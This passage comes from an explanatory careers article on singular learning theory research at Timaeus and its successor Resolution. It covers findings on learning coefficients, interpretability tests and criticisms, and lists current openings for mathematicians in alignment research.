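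Deep linear networks are the natural next test, since Lau and colleagues also had exact values for them. After that, an applicant could try a model with no known answer. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, which came out of the two-day Melbourne hackathon in October 2023, estimated the learning coefficient of a small network trained to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, and all its code was published. Lakkapragada (2025), a statistician at Yale, went further alone, testing whether a rate law of the kind chemists use for reactions also describes transitions between solutions in two toy models. Lakkapragada then summarised the paper in a forum post, *Experiments to understand singular learning theory*, and invited questions and feedback by email. Hoogland had asked for legible work, and a reviewer can read a post like that in a few minutes.

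Wang also suggests choosing a small open problem that matches an organisation's interests, then sending its researchers the results and asking for comments. Wang thinks that doing this at all puts someone well above the average applicant, and that it occasionally persuades an organisation to create a job. Furman's case is consistent with this. The October 2023 announcement listed Furman as an independent researcher collaborating with the team, and by February 2024 Furman was one of its two research assistants.

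## Where the route led and what is open now

Timaeus started with four people in October 2023 and had six, including Furman, in February 2024. It reached eight by early 2025 and had about 20 in April 2026. Timaeus says its funding for 2025 was about $2.5 million.

George Wang, the combinatorialist hired as an assistant in 2023, advanced the furthest of the early recruits. Wang led a study of attention heads that the machine learning conference ICLR chose as a spotlight paper in 2025, then developed patterning with Murfet. By September 2026, Wang was at Resolution and was the first author of the study that applied patterning to a reward model.

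Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, and in 2026 co-founded Resolution. But Murfet helped start Timaeus and never went through its hiring rounds, so Billy Snikkers and Will Troiani may be more typical. They wrote a theory paper with Murfet, mostly while three of its four authors were at Timaeus, and both are now at Resolution.

These people are easy to trace because their names are on papers. Timaeus does not appear to have published what became of its other recruits, and someone who left after a six-month contract could easily be missing from the public record. The careers above show that the route could work, but not how often it did.

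### What the early research found

A geometer's specialised knowledge is only as useful to alignment as the research it supports. Wang's ICLR study tested whether the LLC could be used to distinguish the parts of a network. The ordinary LLC is one number for a whole model. Wang and colleagues refined it by varying only the weights of a single attention head and by measuring the loss on only one kind of text, such as code. They then followed each head through training and found that the heads separated into distinct roles, such as matching brackets or continuing repeated sequences, and came to specialise in particular kinds of text.

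Another study from the same period tested SLT's trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Small transformers learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. The networks memorised the tasks when the training problems came from a small set of them, and learned a general method when the set was large. With sets of intermediate size, they learned the general method first and later switched to memorising. The LLC of the memorising solution rose with the number of tasks, until the solution became too complex for the networks to learn. The free energy formula leads one to expect this behaviour.

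Timaeus also reported that it had scaled LLC estimation to models with billions of parameters. It had feared that larger models would need impractically many samples, but a few hundred often gave consistent measurements. Borrowing techniques from adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each parameter, made the results less sensitive to the settings researchers chose. Consistent measurements aren't necessarily accurate, though, since a sampler can return the same wrong answer every time.

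### Phase transitions become developmental stages

The founders had admitted in 2023 that phase transitions might be rare, which would have undermined the original case for developmental interpretability. Four months later, Timaeus had mixed results. The toy model of superposition did go through phase transitions. The team had also found previously hidden changes in a 3-million-parameter language model and a 50,000-parameter regression model. These changes were consistent with Bayesian phase transitions, but not necessarily fast when measured in training steps.

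Timaeus therefore began to call them "developmental stages", a term from developmental biology. It no longer expected all structure to form this way, only enough of the important structure to make the approach viable. This was a reasonable response to the data, but it weakened the hypothesis, because slow changes are harder to catch in time than sudden ones and a theory that allows both is harder to refute.

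The later work depends much less on the programme's founding hypothesis that networks learn in stages. Researchers can use spectroscopy to examine a finished model without any record of its training, and patterning requires knowing how a model responds to data, whether or not it learned in stages. These newer methods could still work even if the hypothesis is wrong about most of what networks learn.

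### Skalse's objection

Joar Skalse, another AI safety researcher, criticised SLT in a post on the forum LessWrong that drew a long discussion. Skalse did not believe that SLT explained why neural networks generalise (do well on examples they haven't seen).

A theorem in SLT shows that, under suitable conditions, a Bayesian learner's average excess loss on new examples from the same source falls roughly as λ/n, where λ is the learning coefficient and n is the number of training examples. A lower λ therefore means better generalisation. But the theorem takes λ as given and doesn't explain why the tasks people care about should have accurate solutions with a low λ in the networks people use. It would still hold for a network designed so that sensible functions were complex and useless ones simple.

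Later results, including the regression study and the bracket experiment by Wang and Murfet, support SLT as an account of which solution a network learns. In theory, if two solutions have the same loss but their λ values differ by 3/2, a Bayesian learner that has seen 10,000 examples favours the simpler one by about 10,000^(3/2), or a million, to one.

None of this answers Skalse's objection, because the simpler solution need not be the one developers want. Timaeus was still studying the link to Solomonoff induction in April 2026, and that link might help explain why low-λ solutions are often sensible. The objection matters less for a programme that uses λ to measure models than for one that uses it to explain why deep learning works.

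### Reading programs from geometry

Nobody knows exactly how a large neural network works inside, so it is difficult to check whether an interpretability method is right. Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, avoided this problem by studying simple idealised computers whose instructions are fully known. They allowed each instruction to be misread with some probability, which places an ordinary program at a point in a continuous space with a loss landscape around it. They could then change the mix of inputs slightly and compute the susceptibility of each instruction. This gives a matrix with a row for every input and a column for every instruction.

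One of their theorems concerns machines that accept some inputs and reject others. If, after the starting state, no state occurs on the way to both an acceptance and a rejection, the states divide into an accepting side and a rejecting side. The part of the matrix that pairs accepted inputs with instructions on the rejecting side then has rank at most 2, so each of its rows is a combination of the same two patterns. The same holds for rejected inputs and instructions on the accepting side.

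The theorem allows other machines to have low rank too, so Snikkers and colleagues numerically checked 38,019 simple machines that all gave the right answers on a set of test strings. Among these, the low ranks occurred only in machines that kept the two sides separate. Someone with only the susceptibilities could therefore have identified the machines built this way, even though all 38,019 machines behaved identically on the tests.

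The founders hoped mathematicians would produce this kind of result, in which a proof leads to a prediction and an experiment goes beyond the proof. No comparable theorem exists for language models, where the evidence is empirical. Some of it is encouraging. Gordon and colleagues found that the clusters from their 14-million-parameter model remained coherent in models up to 100 times larger.

The reward-model study by Wang and colleagues is more practical. The data weights they computed on a 9-billion-parameter model also reduced bias in models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly worked on a model from a different family. As a side effect, their first attempt made accuracy collapse on sensitive prompts that a chatbot should answer. They traced the collapse to a small class of training examples and confirmed this by experiment.

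A more detailed target then raised overall accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, but the gain on the hardest pairs shrank from 14.2 points to 10.2, and accuracy on a second benchmark fell by 4.3 points. The best published result from a rival method was a 13.2-point gain on the hardest pairs. Patterning is therefore competitive on a real problem, but not yet clearly better.

### An outside test

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran a more demanding test in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how the language model Pythia-1B closes nested brackets correctly. They first switched off components and altered internal signals, without using SLT, and identified a circuit of 26 of 144 components. When they removed the signals that tracked open brackets, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random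 signals of the same size left it between 58% and 63%.

They then compared this circuit with the geometry. In the fully trained model, they ranked the components by LLC and by how much the predictions changed when each was switched off. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64, which is decent agreement for two very different methods. On brackets in natural text the correlation was only 0.16, but some drop was likely because the team had not identified a circuit for natural text.

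The comparison over the course of training was less favourable. An LLC-type estimate tracked changes in importance fairly well for components outside the circuit (correlation 0.47), but hardly at all for those inside it (0.09). The circuit's components became more important by acting more strongly along directions that were already constrained. The LLC roughly counts such directions, so it doesn't measure this increase in strength.

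The test also exposed a problem with sampling. At standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. When the pull back toward the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the pull. Timaeus's consistent measurements could therefore have described a region far from the trained model. The reward-model study also used SGLD, but its retrained models changed broadly as intended, so the samples must have contained some useful information.

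The most awkward finding for a geometer is that, close to the trained model, the ordinary curvature of the loss landscape accounted for almost the whole estimate. The first correction beyond it was typically about 0.03%. Statisticians can measure this curvature without singular learning theory. Snikkers and colleagues give a small example in which susceptibilities detect structure that curvature misses, so the extra geometry can matter in principle. One model and one artificial task aren't enough to show how often it matters in practice. But for a mathematician who joins for the algebraic geometry, its advantage over simpler tools is much clearer in toy models than in language models.

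Other theorists still see the programme as part of a shared effort. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes SLT researchers as using different tools to seek the same basic mechanics of learning, and suggests that the groups could usefully share methods.

### From Timaeus to Resolution

In June 2026 Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi of Timaeus joined three people from the UK government's AI Security Institute to launch a nonprofit called Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist and a former researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, leads the nonprofit's research. Two weeks later the founders renamed it Resolution, because a friend's software-verification startup was already called Sequent. The new name refers partly to the resolution of singularities, the technique from Hironaka's theorem.

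The founders think that superintelligence could arrive within a few years and that the AI companies' largely experimental methods are unlikely to show in advance that it will be safe. They also think theoretical groups have been too small. Resolution argued that none of the existing theory nonprofits had yet affected how the largest models work. A bigger organisation could afford more engineers and computing, and the security that companies may require before sharing their strongest models.

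It could also combine ideas that are incomplete on their own. The founders wrote that SLT might provide "the knobs", meaning when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for. They hope to get that from scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Irving listed the initial areas as learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas, agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers) and philosophy. These areas offer a logician or a probabilist more obvious places to fit in than Timaeus does.

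Resolution is also relying heavily on automated research. Irving argued that theory may be easier to automate than experiments because a proof can be checked, which gives an AI system a clear signal of success. The institute's alignment team had concentrated on building the field, while Irving described the new organisation as "pivoting more to the machines". Resolution still wants human experts, largely to judge which theorems are worth proving, but its plan differs greatly from the recruitment drive Timaeus had in mind in 2023. Resolution's founders are not confident that automation will work in time.

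Resolution has a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, more than 1,100 times the grant Timaeus started with. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and the need for computing. Resolution aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff by mid-2028.

It is unclear whether Timaeus still operates separately. Its main leaders have moved, and the September 2026 papers list Resolution as the affiliation of Murfet, Wang, Snikkers and Troiani. For a mathematician who wants to work with this group, Resolution is now the first place to look.

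### What a mathematician can apply for now

Resolution invites theorists to apply for its research scientist posts. In September 2026 the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board listed a general research scientist role that could be done in Berkeley, in London or remotely.

Resolution's requirements for its philosophy team give some idea of what it looks for. For the *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* role, it asked for a doctorate in a relevant field, such as mathematics, or a record of rigorous research. Candidates without publications in alignment could explain why they were changing direction. Selection began with a CV and cover letter, followed by a short interview, a paid work test, possibly further conversations, and references. Resolution gave preference to applications received by 28 September.

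That post, based in Berkeley, offered a salary of $236,000 to $930,000. The minimum was above the $200,000 maximum that Timaeus had offered in April and nearly seven times the annual rate for its first assistants. Resolution offered in-person engineers the same range, but remote salaries started at $141,000, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. Theorists' pay is probably similar.

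The main obstacle is a lack of experience. Resolution does not currently plan to hire or develop early-career researchers who need substantial mentorship. Its founders acknowledged that this could harm those researchers' prospects, partly because Resolution may hire experienced people who would otherwise have started their own groups. They asked for ideas for creating postdoc-like positions in the field, and the grant includes a small budget for outside research.

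A professor who is new to alignment could be a good candidate, since the restriction is on research experience, not knowledge of the field. The geometer with a doctorate and a few papers is a borderline case and would need to show that they can choose and finish a project without much supervision. A new graduate is very unlikely to get in. Wang began in an assistantship with mentorship and training, which Resolution doesn't plan to offer.

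Other groups also want mathematicians, though several of their 2026 rounds have closed. In March, Simplex advertised a full-time post in Emeryville, California, to develop a theory of the internal structure of neural networks (*Research Scientist*, 2026). That post may no longer be open. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, was advertising for a "mathematical scientist" in September. Principia, a London group that builds solvable models of how networks learn, offered two or three six-month fellowships at $40,000 to $50,000 each. Programming experience was a plus but not required, and applications closed in February. Dovetail, which works on agent foundations, ran a purely mathematical ten-week fellowship at £30 an hour for people living in the UK. It was the most accessible of these openings to beginners, accepting anyone from strong undergraduates to postdocs. Applications closed in May and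 the fellowship was due to finish by mid-August, so newcomers would have to wait for another round, which depends on funding.
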